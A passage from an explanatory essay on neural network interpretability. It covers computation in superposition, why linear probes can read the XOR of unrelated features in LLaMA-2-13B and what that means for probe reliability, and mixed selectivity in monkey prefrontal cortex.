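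They also show how to come close to the limit with a network that has on the order of $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ neurons and $m'\log^2 m'$ parameters, uses a constant number of layers and makes no errors. Each AND gets its own random set of neurons, or *output channel*, and the network sends both inputs there. For inputs that take part in many ANDs (more than about 32 if there are a million outputs), these channels would interfere too much, so the network handles those inputs differently. When both inputs in a pair are of this kind, it uses a scheme closer to that of Hänni and colleagues, in which each input reuses one random set of neurons for all its pairs.

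The construction assumes that only a few inputs are active. For $v$ active inputs, the required network size grows by a factor on the order of $v2^v\log m$. Even without the logarithm, that factor is 10,240 for ten active features, and it is impractically large for the nearly 300 latents per token that Templeton and colleagues found active in Claude 3 Sonnet. Adler and Shavit acknowledge this limitation and that the construction handles only yes-or-no features. Hänni and colleagues' deep circuits scale better, since their width grows with the square of the number of active features, but for 300 active features that is still a factor of 90,000.

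Superposition also works for computations other than ANDs. *Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) shows how to pack many small networks, each with its own arbitrary task, into one large network, as long as each input uses only a few of them. The number of small networks that fit grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights in the large network rather than the number of neurons, which agrees with Adler and Shavit's emphasis on parameters.

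### What training finds

All these networks have hand-picked weights. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained small networks on the universal AND to see whether they would learn the same solution. Most had 100 inputs with three active at a time, a layer of 1,000 neurons and a linear readout for every pair of inputs. The inputs and outputs weren't in superposition, so the networks were short only of neurons.

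Each neuron in the trained networks also had just two different input weights, but neither was zero. A typical neuron had a weight of about 0.1 on three-quarters of the inputs and about $-0.25$ on the rest. Every neuron therefore read every input, and each also contributed to every output. The networks were this dense even with 4,950 neurons, enough for each pair of inputs to have its own.

Sorting the neurons by their weights on inputs $i$ and $j$ shows how it works. Newgas uses a bias of 0.05 and ignores the other inputs at first.

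| Weights on $i$ and $j$ | Neither active | Only $i$ active | Only $j$ active | Both active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| High, low | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Low, high | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Low, low | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the readout adds the averages of the first and last groups, subtracts those of the middle two and multiplies the result by 4, it gets 1 when both inputs are active and 0 otherwise. Essentially the same method works in a random layer, where the readout compares neurons whose two weights are the same with neurons whose weights differ.

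A third active input shifts each neuron's sum by either 0.1 or $-0.25$. When $i$ is absent, a neuron's weight on $i$ doesn't affect its sum, so the groups still cancel on average and the reading stays at 0. When both are active, the reading averages 1.05. The dense circuit avoids the sparse circuit's false positives, but its neurons are noisier, and it relies on averaging over hundreds of them.

Newgas estimates the variance of the readings at about $s^2/d$ for the dense circuit and $s/(\sqrt d\log^2 m)$ for the sparse one, so the dense circuit should be more accurate when few inputs are active. The argument is approximate and applies to much larger networks than the ones he trained. For 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, Hänni and colleagues' formula gives $p = 0.67$, so their "sparse" neurons would read two-thirds of the inputs. Weight decay, which penalises the sum of squared weights during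 training, also favours dense circuits. A hundred weights of 0.01 have the same total as one weight of 1, but their penalty is a hundredth as large.

It isn't clear how much these networks learned. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, the readout weights followed a similar pattern, and the two-valued weights improved the loss over the random ones only by a constant factor. With about ten or more active inputs, some networks, especially those with no more neurons than inputs, added 0.4 for each active member of the pair instead of computing the AND.

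A different toy model had seemed to show that networks learn to compute in superposition. Dan Braun and colleagues trained 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, and the network did better than it could have by handling 50 inputs and ignoring the rest. But Bhagat and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the improvement to an accident of the set-up. A noisy residual connection had mixed the inputs, so that the network was in effect learning

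$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx$$

for some matrix $M$. The improvement grew with the size of $M$ and vanished without it.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection and changed the loss. The network computed only half of the 100 functions when trained on squared error, but computed all of them about equally well when trained on the fourth power of the error. The fourth power gives large errors more weight. Errors of 1 and 0 on two features add up to less than errors of 0.75 and 0.75 when squared (1 against 1.13), but to more when raised to the fourth power (1 against 0.63). Every exponent they tried above 2 had the same effect.

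This time the solution was sparse. Each input strongly activated a "codeword" of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 codewords. When the researchers moved one feature's neuron values onto another feature's codeword of the same length, the output always switched to the other feature. They also rebuilt the network from its list of codewords and three numbers (the weight inside a codeword, the weight outside it and the scale of the readout). The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times that of the original, compared with 28 times for computing half the functions and ignoring the rest. This is convincing evidence of computation in superposition in a trained network, and the codewords resemble the random codes that Hänni and colleagues proposed.

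Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, found the same dependence on the loss in a set of 400 small networks. They measured the interference left by the best linear readout. For $F$ features in $d$ dimensions, its mean square can't fall below

$$\frac{F-d}{d(F-1)},$$

which for three features in a plane is $\tfrac14$, the value that the triangle achieves. Networks trained on the fourth power came within 0.02 per cent of this minimum, while those trained on squared error had 19 to 32 times as much interference. Random directions also come very close to the minimum, so reaching it doesn't take any clever arrangement.

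The directions in published models are less evenly arranged than random ones. Borobia and colleagues found up to 20 per cent more interference in 24 SAE dictionaries and 16 MLP weight matrices than in random directions of the same number and dimension, and all 40 showed some excess. SAEs trained on a randomly initialised copy of one model stayed within 1 per cent of the minimum, so the excess interference seems to come from what models learn. Proofs based on random directions may therefore somewhat underestimate interference in real models, although the directions in an SAE's dictionary may not be the ones its model uses.

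### Possible, and hard to see in the weights

These results remove one objection to the strong version by showing that a layer can compute many more features than it has neurons, and that later layers can use them. They aren't evidence that language models work this way, because the constructions assume that the inputs are sparse sums of atoms. Hänni and colleagues think it is an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse.

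The trained examples have one hidden layer and artificial inputs, and which solution they learn depends on the task and the loss. Adler and Shavit report that their output channels also emerge in small networks trained by gradient descent. They cite *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, in which Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) decoded several such networks from their weights alone. But language models train on the probability they give to the next token, not on squared error or its fourth power, and nobody has shown which of these circuits, if any, this loss favours.

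The dense circuits also show that the strong version doesn't require sparse weights, so dense weights aren't evidence against it. Newgas's network has a short description in terms of features, since each output is the AND of two inputs, but all 1,000 neurons help compute each of the 4,950 ANDs. Dense weights do make the strong version harder to test, because no small set of connections is responsible for any one AND, and removing any single neuron would slightly disturb every output.

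## Why can the XOR of two unrelated features be read off linearly?

If a layer with random weights can make the AND of two features readable, probes may find many combinations of features that a network has no use for. The most puzzling case is XOR (exclusive or), which is true when exactly one of two properties is present. In January 2024, Sam Marks found that a linear probe could tell from a language model's activations whether a sentence had exactly one of two properties, beginning with "Alice:" and containing the word "not". A model has no obvious use for that combination. If every such combination counts as a feature, the strong version's list of features becomes impossibly long.

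### Lifting one corner of a square

Suppose that two features $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, and that the activation is simply $(a, b)$. The four combinations are the corners of a square. The line $a + b = 1.5$ separates $(1,1)$ from the other corners, so AND is linearly readable, and the line $a + b = 0.5$ does the same for OR. For XOR, a line would have to put $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ on one side and $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ on the other. No line can do this, because for any weights $w$

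$$w\cdot(1,0) + w\cdot(0,1) = w\cdot(1,1) + w\cdot(0,0).$$

The two pairs have the same total, so both members of one pair can't be above a threshold while both members of the other are below it. *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) points out that only XOR and its complement have this problem among the 16 possible functions of two yes-or-no variables. If the four corners are equally common, a linear probe can reach at most 75 per cent accuracy, for instance by computing OR, which is wrong only when both features are present.

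A third coordinate equal to $ab$ lifts the corner $(1,1)$ out of the plane. Since

$$a \oplus b = a + b - 2ab,$$

XOR is now a dot product with $(1, 1, -2)$. The four points are the corners of a tetrahedron, and a plane can separate any set of corners from the rest, so all 16 Boolean functions of the two features can be read off linearly.

The lift can be very small. Suppose the activation is

$$h = a\,u + b\,v + \delta\,ab\,w,$$

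where $u$, $v$ and $w$ have length 1 and are at right angles. The readout $\left(u + v - \tfrac{2}{\delta}w\right)\cdot h$ gives the XOR exactly. At $\delta = 0.1$ it needs a weight of 20 on $w$, while reading $a$ takes a weight of only 1 on $u$. Noise therefore disturbs the XOR about 20 times as much, but if there is little enough noise, the probe will still be right every time.

XOR can be read off linearly whenever the four average activations don't lie in one plane and the noise is low. If $a$ and $b$ each add a separate contribution, the four averages always lie in a plane. A readable XOR therefore means some nonlinear step has combined the two features, but that step need not have computed XOR.

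### Alice, Bob and bananas

Marks had expected the opposite result. He was discussing an experiment by a Google DeepMind team with one of its members, Rohin Shah. The team had tested a method for finding a model's direction for truth without labels, using texts that ended in an irrelevant word, "banana" or "shed". Shah explained some odd results by saying that the model linearly represented the XOR of the irrelevant word and the answer given in the text. Marks thought this absurd and set out to refute it, but his experiments supported Shah. (Shah had made the claim only about that experiment, and guessed that XORs might be common elsewhere. The general claim, that models make the XOR of any two readable features readable, is Marks's own formulation.)

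Marks drew his sentences from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which used simple true and false statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", along with negated versions. He took 1,500 statements of each kind and put "Alice:" in front of half and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Each sentence then had three yes-or-no features: whether it began with "Alice:", whether it contained "not", and whether it was true. He recorded the activations of LLaMA-2-13B at layer 14, on the final full stop, and trained linear probes on 80 per cent of the sentences.

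The probes classified the XORs with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on the remaining sentences. They did so again when the name came at the end of the sentence, and when the input was a random passage followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

The probe has to be judged on unseen sentences because LLaMA-2-13B's activations have 5,120 dimensions, more than enough for it to fit any labels on the 2,400 training examples. *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* explains the power of high dimensions with Cover's theorem, which implies that a flat boundary can divide almost any arrangement of points in almost any way until there are nearly twice as many points as dimensions.

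In another test, Marks subtracted the average activation of the negated sentences from each negated sentence's activation, and did the same for the ordinary sentences using their own average. The two groups then have the same average, so no linear probe can get good accuracy for "not". A linear probe could still read the XOR of "Alice" and "not". In the equation above, the subtraction leaves the difference between Alice and Bob pointing along $u$ in ordinary sentences and along $u + \delta w$ in negated ones. A probe can read the XOR by giving a positive reading along the first direction and a negative reading along the second.

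The XOR of "not" and "true" is whether the city is in the country the sentence names, because a negated sentence is true when the city is not in that country. A model would have good reason to work this out before dealing with the negation, which makes this XOR less surprising. The XORs that need explaining are those with no obvious use, such as that of "Alice" and "not", or "true" and "banana".

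### Controls and exceptions

XOR might be linearly readable because the input passes through many nonlinear layers, regardless of what those layers have learned. To test this, Marks shuffled the numbers within each of LLaMA-2-13B's weight matrices, which preserves many of their statistics but destroys what the model has learned. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" separately, since each token has the same initial vector every time it appears. But the probe for their XOR didn't beat the 75 per cent accuracy achieved by predicting OR instead.

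Some probes on the shuffled network scored well below 50 per cent, which made one reader doubt the experiment. Marks traced the low scores to how he had split the data. For example, half of the statements about India are true, so if the training set contains more of the true ones, the test set will contain more of the false ones. A probe that learns to label statements about India as true will then do worse than guessing. Marks reran the probes with 10,000 inputs, mainly to check that this problem went away.

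In a test on artificial data, another researcher passed lists of 1s and −1s through ten random ReLU layers, each of which added its output to its input. The XOR of two entries could be read off linearly when the list consisted of many copies of a much shorter one, but not when every entry was a separate feature. Repetition probably helps because it gives each feature a larger share of a neuron's input, so two features interact much more strongly in each neuron. With 1,000 separate entries, each accounts for a thousandth of the variance in a random neuron's input, while with ten entries repeated 100 times, each accounts for a tenth.

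Random layers can therefore make XORs readable under favourable conditions, as Hänni and colleagues proved for ANDs, but the shuffled LLaMA didn't meet those conditions. It may still have contained a very faint signal, since a probe can't find much in 5,120 dimensions with only 2,400 examples. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) similarly argues that, in vision models, any sufficiently rich set of nonlinear functions of the input, even a random one, lets a linear probe read the variables behind an image, so a good probe result doesn't show that the network has organised its activations around those variables.

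XORs are also not readable in every trained model. Someone who tried to repeat the result on a different language model, pairing "Alice" with the sentiment of Amazon reviews, provisionally found accuracy of over 90 per cent for each feature but at most 75 per cent for the XOR, no better than a probe would do by computing OR instead. In another attempt, on the very small model Pythia-70M, XOR accuracy exceeded 75 per cent only at the last layer and at one stage of training.

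Othello-GPT is another exception. Linear probes could read whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, but not whether it was black. A disc's being black is the XOR of its belonging to the player about to move and its being white's turn. The general claim is therefore false for at least one network, which leaves the question of why XORs can be read linearly in LLaMA-2-13B.

### Useful, prepared in advance or incidental

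Shah suggested that XORs might be useful. With directions for $a$, $b$ and $a \oplus b$, later layers can read any function of the two features with a single dot product. If a model learned only the XORs it needed, few three-way XORs would be readable, since they would seldom be useful. Removing an XOR should also change the model's output, because the model would depend on it. This explanation fits negation well, but not the XOR of unrelated features such as "true" and "banana".

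A variation on this idea is that early layers, which have little information about the task, might compute many combinations from which later layers select. XORs should then be most common in early layers and disappear later unless the model uses them. Training that rewards sparsity should also remove many of them. Marks objected that early layers could combine simple properties of words, such as "Alice" and "not", but not "Alice" and "true", because the model can't determine whether a statement is true until it has processed it.

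The XOR could also be a side effect of computing other things. One commenter proposed that a network computes $a$ slightly differently when $b$ is present. Suppose an attention head copies information about both features to the final token. Its attention weights must add up to 1, so the more it attends to the source of $b$, the less it copies from the source of $a$. An MLP neuron that responds to both features can cause a similar shift. The direction for $a$ then changes slightly but consistently with $b$, which is enough for a probe to read off the XOR.

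Marks gave the most weight to another incidental explanation. A model may have a useful feature for a particular combination, such as one for Michael Jordan that is active when the first name is Michael and the surname is Jordan. If $a$ and $b$ are 0 or 1 depending on whether each name is present, then $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ is their AND, and $a + b - 2f$ is their XOR. An arbitrary pair has no such combined feature, but a probe could add up weak signals from many other features that are slightly correlated with the AND. He found it a little surprising that this would give nearly perfect accuracy.

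| Explanation | XORs it predicts | A test that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The XOR is useful | Mostly those the model needs, and few of three or more features | Removing the XOR changes the output |
| The model prepares combinations in advance | Most XORs of features available in early layers | Unused XORs fade in later layers |
| The code for $a$ shifts with $b$ | XORs of features that share heads or neurons, all with a weak signal | XORs appear in a network built to compute only $a$ and $b$ |
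| Other features correlate with the AND | XORs of features that have many such correlates | Removing those correlates makes the XOR unreadable |

All four explanations are compatible with the shuffled control, because each relies on something the model has learned. The XOR's weak signal favours the explanations that treat it as a side effect. When Marks ranked the directions in LLaMA-2-13B's activations by how much the activations varied along them, "not" appeared along the first and "Alice" along the third, but their XOR only began to show from the sixth. A useful XOR might also have a weak signal if the model needed it less than its basic features, and Shah expected both kinds of explanation to be partly right. But the XOR's uselessness, weak signal and failure to appear in some models are together what one would expect from a side effect. Nobody in that discussion tested the strongest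 prediction of the view that the XOR is useful, which is that removing it would change what the model does.

### When a feature never changes in training

Marks's main worry was that readable XORs could make probes fail on new kinds of data. Suppose one trains a probe for $a$ on texts in which $b$ never occurs. On those texts, $a$ and $a \oplus b$ are always the same, so the labels don't determine which of them the probe learns, even though the two are always opposite when $b$ is present.

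In practice, the probe will learn a mixture. Code present as 1 and absent as −1, so that the product $ab$ records the XOR, and let

$$h = s_a a\,e_1 + s_b b\,e_2 + s_x ab\,e_3,$$

where $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ are at right angles and the numbers $s$ say how strong each signal is. While $b$ is always −1, the third coordinate is $-s_x a$. A standard linear classifier gives each coordinate a weight in proportion to how far apart it puts the two classes, so the probe is $(s_a, 0, -s_x)$. Its readings are

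$$(s_a^2 + s_x^2)\,a \;\text{ when } b = -1, \qquad (s_a^2 - s_x^2)\,a \;\text{ when } b = 1.$$

If the basic feature and the XOR are equally strong, the reading is zero on the new texts, so the probe does no better than chance. Marks argued that probes should then fail after almost any change in the data, but they often work reasonably well. Shah replied that basic features are probably stronger. If the basic feature $a$ is twice as strong as the XOR, the reading falls from 5 to 3 (in units of $s_x^2$) but keeps the right sign, so the probe still classifies every text correctly, though with less confidence.

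Marks's own results fit this reply. A truth probe he trained on sentences beginning with "Alice:" also worked on sentences beginning with "Bob:", but one trained on sentences without "not" did much worse on sentences with it. The XOR of "true" and "not" is whether the city named in the sentence is in the country named, which is probably a strong signal in its own right.

Even if $a$ is much stronger than each XOR, many weak XORs can add up and make a probe for $a$ unreliable. Suppose that 100 features never change in the training data, and that the XOR of each with $a$ is a tenth as strong as $a$. With $s_a = 1$, the probe's reading on the training data is $1 + 100 \times 0.01 = 2$. Each of the 100 features that changes in the new data lowers the reading by 0.02, so it falls to zero if they all change. Probes would therefore get gradually worse as the new data became less like the training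 data, and Marks says this is the usual pattern.

Newgas gives another reason why a probe would favour the basic feature. Write $G_{hl}$ for the average output of the neurons in his dense network with a high weight on input $i$ and a low weight on input $j$, and similarly for the other three groups. With his example values, the readouts are

$$i = 4G_{hh} + \tfrac83 G_{hl} - 4G_{lh} - \tfrac83 G_{ll}, \qquad i \oplus j = \tfrac{20}{3}G_{hl} + \tfrac{20}{3}G_{lh} - \tfrac{40}{3}G_{ll}.$$

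The weight vector for the XOR is about 2.4 times as long as the one for $i$. Most training methods penalise large weights, so they favour the basic feature. Newgas notes that this preference can reverse when the penalty uses the weights' absolute values instead of their squares.

A probe trained only on data where $j$ is inactive can use even smaller weights: 4, 4, −2 and −2 on the four groups in the same order. Its output is 0.2 when $i$ is absent and 1.2 when $i$ is present, so a threshold of 0.7 separates them. When $j$ becomes active, the outputs are 0.3 and 1.0. The same threshold still works, but with a smaller margin, as Shah suggested.

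Real probes for truth often fail on new data. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes widely failed to transfer between tasks, and that most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The paper calls this near-orthogonal, although unrelated directions are usually much closer to a right angle. XORs could make probes differ this much. In the example above, a probe trained with $b$ absent and one trained with $b$ present have a cosine similarity of $(s_a^2 - s_x^2)/(s_a^2 + s_x^2)$, which is below 0.5 if the XOR is more than 58 per cent as strong as $a$. But separate features for different kinds of truth would produce the same result, and that explanation is closer to the paper's interpretation.

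Ordinary correlations can mislead probes too. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that truth probes failed on negated statements even when the training data included other negated statements, and concluded that the probes had learned something that merely correlated with truth. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts this concern but argues that a successful probe still shows that the activations carry information correlated with its target. XORs give probes more such correlates to learn. In a film review followed by a statement that its sentiment is positive, the XOR of "awesome" and "positive" would help a probe predict whether the statement is correct, even if the model did not represent truth.

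Shah didn't consider this a new kind of failure, since a constant feature only makes $a$ and $a \oplus b$ correlated, and correlated features always cause trouble for probes. Marks accepted this description but thought nobody could rid a dataset of correlations with every possible combination of features. If $b$ is present in half of the training texts, independently of $a$, then $a \oplus b$ is uncorrelated with $a$, but researchers can only vary the features they have thought of.

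### How many features would that make?

If every readable direction counts as a feature, the XORs of pairs of 100 basic features add 4,950 more. Including XORs of larger groups brings the number of added features to $2^{100} - 101$, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, which is far too many to list.

A network with many features can't make the XOR of every subset of them linearly readable. If $n$ features can occur in any combination, we can make a table with a row for each of the $2^n$ combinations, a column for each XOR, and 1 or −1 in each cell. If linear probes can read every XOR from $d$ dimensions, some matrix of rank at most $d + 1$ must have the same pattern of signs as the table. A theorem by Jürgen Forster implies that such a matrix has rank at least $2^{n/2}$. 100 features would therefore need at least about $10^{15}$ dimensions, and the 5,120 dimensions of LLaMA-2-13B are enough for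 at most 24 features. Shah expected XORs of three or more features to be much rarer than XORs of pairs, because they would be less useful and any incidental signal would be weaker.

The pairs alone would still swamp the list. For 100 features there are about 50 times as many pairs as features, and for a million there are 500 billion. Accuracy can't exclude them, particularly if features are as sparse as the strong version says. If each of two independent features is present in 5 per cent of texts, both are present in only 0.25 per cent, so a probe that computes OR is 99.75 per cent accurate for XOR without any nonlinear step. (Marks's features were each present about half the time, which is why his baseline was 75 per cent.)

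Logic doesn't determine which features are basic either, because the XOR of any two of $a$, $b$ and $a \oplus b$ is the third. For a statement that a city is or is not in a country, "the city is in that country" is the XOR of "the statement is true" and "the statement contains 'not'", but "the statement is true" is equally the XOR of the other two.

One could instead count only directions with a strong signal. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* proposes checks of this sort, including whether a network's variation is concentrated in the directions that carry the variables and whether a probe still works on unfamiliar data. But variation also depends on how often a feature occurs. A basic feature with strength 1, present in one text in a thousand, has a variance of about 0.001. The weak term $\delta\,ab$, with $\delta = 0.1$ and each feature present half the time, has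 a variance of about 0.0019, so ranking directions by variance would put this side effect ahead of the basic feature.

The strong version of the hypothesis concerns the features a network uses, so a readable XOR is not a counterexample. The activation $a\,u + b\,v + \delta\,ab\,w$ is a sum of three atoms, none of which represents the XOR. If later layers ignore the component along $w$, it belongs to the remainder. If they use it, the dictionary must include $w$, but they might use the component as an AND, as part of an XOR or to correct their reading of $a$. Changing this component alters the readings of AND, OR and XOR together, so an effect on the output would show that the network uses the combination of $a$ and $b$, but not which function of them it computes. Identifying the function requires examining the weights that later layers give to all three directions.

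## What do prefrontal neurons with mixed selectivity show about sparse linear coding?

The prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain just behind the forehead, helps animals remember things and follow rules. Many of its neurons respond to specific combinations of circumstances, for example to one picture but only during one of two tasks. Neuroscientists call this *mixed selectivity*, and some think brains need it because it makes combinations such as XOR readable. Few of these neurons stand for any one thing, but whether that is evidence against sparse linear coding depends on how they mix the things they respond to.

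### How a neuron can mix two variables

Suppose that two variables in a task, $a$ and $b$, are each 0 or 1, and that a neuron's firing rate differs from its resting rate by

$$r = \alpha a + \beta b + \gamma ab.$$

If only $\alpha$ or only $\beta$ is non-zero, the neuron responds to one variable and has *pure* selectivity. If both are non-zero and $\gamma$ is zero, it has *linear mixed* selectivity, and its response to the two variables together is the sum of its responses to each. If $\gamma$ is non-zero, it has *nonlinear mixed* selectivity.

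Variables can still be decoded linearly when individual neurons mix them linearly. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are each 1 when present and 0 when absent, and two neurons have responses $r_1 = a + b$ and $r_2 = a - b$. Neither neuron alone always determines $a$, because $r_1$ is 1 when either variable is present alone, and $r_2$ is 0 both when neither is present and when both are. But $(r_1 + r_2)/2$ is exactly $a$, and $(r_1 - r_2)/2$ is exactly $b$. The two variables have the directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, which are not aligned with the axes of the individual neurons.

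For a whole population, we can collect the neurons' values of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ into three vectors $u$, $v$ and $w$, so that

$$h = a\,u + b\,v + ab\,w.$$

Nonlinear mixing adds the direction $w$, which lifts one corner of the square and makes XOR readable. *Why neurons mix* (Fusi, Miller and Rigotti, 2016) calculates how many dimensions it can add when each of the two variables has $k$ values. Pure neurons can fill at most $2k - 1$ dimensions, with $k - 1$ for each variable and one for the population's overall distance from zero. Linear mixing can't raise this limit, but nonlinear mixing can give each of the $k^2$ combinations its own dimension, which raises the limit from 19 to 100 when $k = 10$.

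*Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits* classifies real neurons by a common method. It predicts each neuron's firing rate from the two variables alone, then checks whether an interaction term improves the prediction. The result depends partly on the scale used for firing rates. Suppose a neuron fires 10 times a second at rest and either variable doubles its rate. The four rates are 10, 20, 20 and 40, so $\gamma$ is 10, but on a logarithmic scale the two effects add, with no interaction. The usual test makes most sense if we assume that the neurons receiving these signals add up firing rates.

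### A memory task with 24 conditions

Fusi and colleagues base much of their case on an experiment that Mattia Rigotti and colleagues published in 2013. Two monkeys saw two objects, one after the other, and had to remember the objects and their order. In some blocks of trials, they then saw another sequence and had to release a bar if it matched the first (recognition). In others, they saw three objects and had to look at the two they remembered, in the right order (recall). The first object was one of four and the second was one of the remaining three, so the two tasks together had 24 conditions.

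The researchers analysed 237 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex. One responded to object C when it was shown first, and responded more strongly during recognition than during recall. Another responded mainly to objects A and D when they were shown second, after object C, and only during recall.

To measure dimensionality, one could count the axes needed to locate the average responses to the 24 conditions. But any noise in those averages pushes them off whatever plane they lie on, so the count would nearly always come out at the maximum. Rigotti and colleagues counted classifications instead. A linear reader, which compares a weighted sum of firing rates with a threshold, answers yes or no to each condition, and there are $2^{24}$ (about 16.8 million) ways of assigning those answers. They estimated how many of these a linear reader could get right on trials it had not trained on,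 which rules out classifications that rely on noise. If the number is $N$, the dimensionality is

$$d = \log_2 N.$$

The formula is approximate. It gives 3.8 instead of 3 for the four corners of a square, where a linear reader can perform 14 of the 16 classifications.

In the delay after the second object, the estimated dimensionality reached its maximum of 24. Simulated neurons with pure selectivity and the same amount of noise gave fewer than 8 dimensions. This agrees with the earlier counting rule, which allows three dimensions for each of the two objects, one for the task and one for the offset, or 8 in total. Eight dimensions correspond to only 256 classifications.

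This maximum is a limit of the experiment rather than the brain, because 24 conditions can't reveal more than 24 dimensions, however many neurons are recorded. The estimate also rose with the number of neurons. To extend it beyond 237 neurons, the researchers created extra ones by swapping the object labels of recorded neurons, and they checked that this didn't add dimensions artificially. The neurons were recorded in different sessions, so the whole population was never observed at once.

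### Information that no single neuron shows

In another analysis, Rigotti and colleagues removed each neuron's ordinary selectivity for task type by adding noise until its average firing rate was the same in recognition and recall. They kept the differences between individual conditions. At the start of the trial, a decoder's accuracy in identifying the monkey's task was then at chance. It rose as the objects appeared, and rose further with more neurons.

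The remaining information was in how neurons responded to combinations of task and object. For example, a neuron that responds to object A during recognition and equally to object B during recall has the same average rate in both tasks. But when the activity of other neurons identifies the object, this neuron's activity distinguishes the two tasks.

Because the averages are equal, a linear decoder's average output must still be the same for both tasks. It therefore can't put every recognition condition above the threshold and every recall condition below it, and must get at least one wrong. At best, it can classify one of two conditions correctly before the first object appears, seven of eight after the first object and 23 of 24 after the second. This rising limit may be part of why accuracy rose during the trial.

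The monkeys' mistakes provide some evidence that nonlinear mixing matters for behaviour. Rigotti and colleagues compared correct and incorrect recall trials, using the 121 neurons for which they had enough of both. Dimensionality was close to the maximum of 12 on correct trials and clearly lower on errors. The neurons still encoded both objects on error trials, since a decoder could identify them just as well as on correct trials. The difference in dimensionality remained when the researchers subtracted the linear part of each neuron's response, but was negligible when they subtracted the nonlinear part instead.

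This is weaker evidence than an intervention would provide, because a lapse of attention could disrupt the mixing and separately cause the mistake. Rigotti and colleagues suggest that influences from outside the task may have caused the drop, because strong nonlinear mixing is more sensitive to them than pure selectivity is.

### Flexibility and its price

Fusi and colleagues argue that high dimensionality provides flexibility. A downstream neuron can learn almost any response to the task conditions by adjusting its own incoming connections, without any change in the population that sends it input. They also note that training a monkey on one demanding task engages about 40 per cent of randomly sampled prefrontal neurons. If each neuron could serve only one task, the monkey would run out of neurons after two or three tasks.

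A network can mix its inputs in this way without learning to. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* examined a reservoir, a model in which the connections between neurons are random and fixed. About 99.9 per cent of its 1,000 neurons had mixed selectivity. Finding mixed selectivity is therefore poor evidence that anything uses it, as with the ANDs in random layers.

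The drawback is that a readout may generalize poorly to conditions it wasn't trained on. Fusi and colleagues give the example of judging which of two sounds is louder, using one neuron for each ear. Only the difference between the neurons' firing rates matters, but a readout trained on a few noisy examples may also fit an accidental pattern in their sum. Reducing the activity to one dimension, the difference, prevents this.

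Barak, Rigotti and Fusi (2013), in *The Sparseness of Mixed Selectivity Neurons Controls the Generalization–Discrimination Trade-Off*, connect the trade-off between generalization and discrimination to the fraction of neurons that respond to each input. A simple model shows why. Each neuron adds up its inputs with random weights and responds only above a threshold. Suppose two inputs have a correlation of 0.9. If half of the neurons respond to each input, 86 per cent of those that respond to one also respond to the other. This overlap falls to 69 per cent if 10 per cent of neurons respond to each input, and to 54 per cent if only 1 per cent do. A large overlap helps the network generalize between two views of the same object, but makes it harder to discriminate between similar objects that need different responses.

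Fruit flies seem to use a compromise to encode smells. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* considers what would happen if each odour activated just one of the about 2,000 cells in the relevant layer. The fly could then represent only about 2,000 odours, would miss an odour whenever its cell failed to respond, and couldn't apply what it had learned about one mixture to a similar one.

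Rigotti and colleagues found that prefrontal responses were fairly dense and that neurons tuned to a single condition contributed little to the high dimensionality. Dense firing doesn't count against a sparse linear code, which requires few active features, not few active neurons. If each feature is spread across all the neurons, every neuron can fire when only three features are active.

### A test on conditions left out of training

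Flexibility and generalisation can coexist. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) recorded from monkeys that had learned to respond to four images in two contexts. The context determined whether to release or hold a button for each image, and which images earned a reward. After 50 to 70 trials, the context switched without any signal, changing the rules for all four images. Once the monkeys had encountered the change with one image, they performed above chance on images they hadn't yet seen since the switch, so they had evidently inferred that the context was different.

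The researchers asked whether the neurons represented context in a way that would support this kind of inference. They trained a linear decoder to tell the contexts apart on some conditions, such as the rewarded ones, and tested it on the others. They call the average result over all such splits *cross-condition generalisation performance*. An ordinary decoding test holds back some trials but trains on every condition, so it can succeed even if the conditions are scattered at random, whereas the cross-condition test would stay at chance.

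Training a decoder under some conditions and testing it under the rest is also a better way to check for an atom than using an ordinary probe. If context adds the same vector to the activity regardless of the other variables, a decoder for context should work under the conditions it wasn't trained on.

Bernardi and colleagues measured flexibility with *shattering dimensionality*, which is a linear decoder's average accuracy across all 35 ways of splitting eight conditions into two groups of four.

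A slightly distorted square does well on both measures. If the two variables are coded as $1$ and $-1$, the activity can be written as $(a, b, \delta ab)$, where $\delta$ sets the amount of distortion. A decoder for $a$ trained only where $b = 1$ gives weaker readings where $b = -1$, like the probes Marks worried about, but the readings are right on average as long as $\delta$ is below 1. If each coordinate has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 and $\delta$ is 0.5, the decoder is 99.96 per cent accurate on the conditions left out of its training, and the third coordinate alone gives the XOR with 99.4 per cent accuracy. At $\delta = 0.9$ the XOR is even easier to decode, but the decoder's accuracy on the new conditions falls to 76 per cent.

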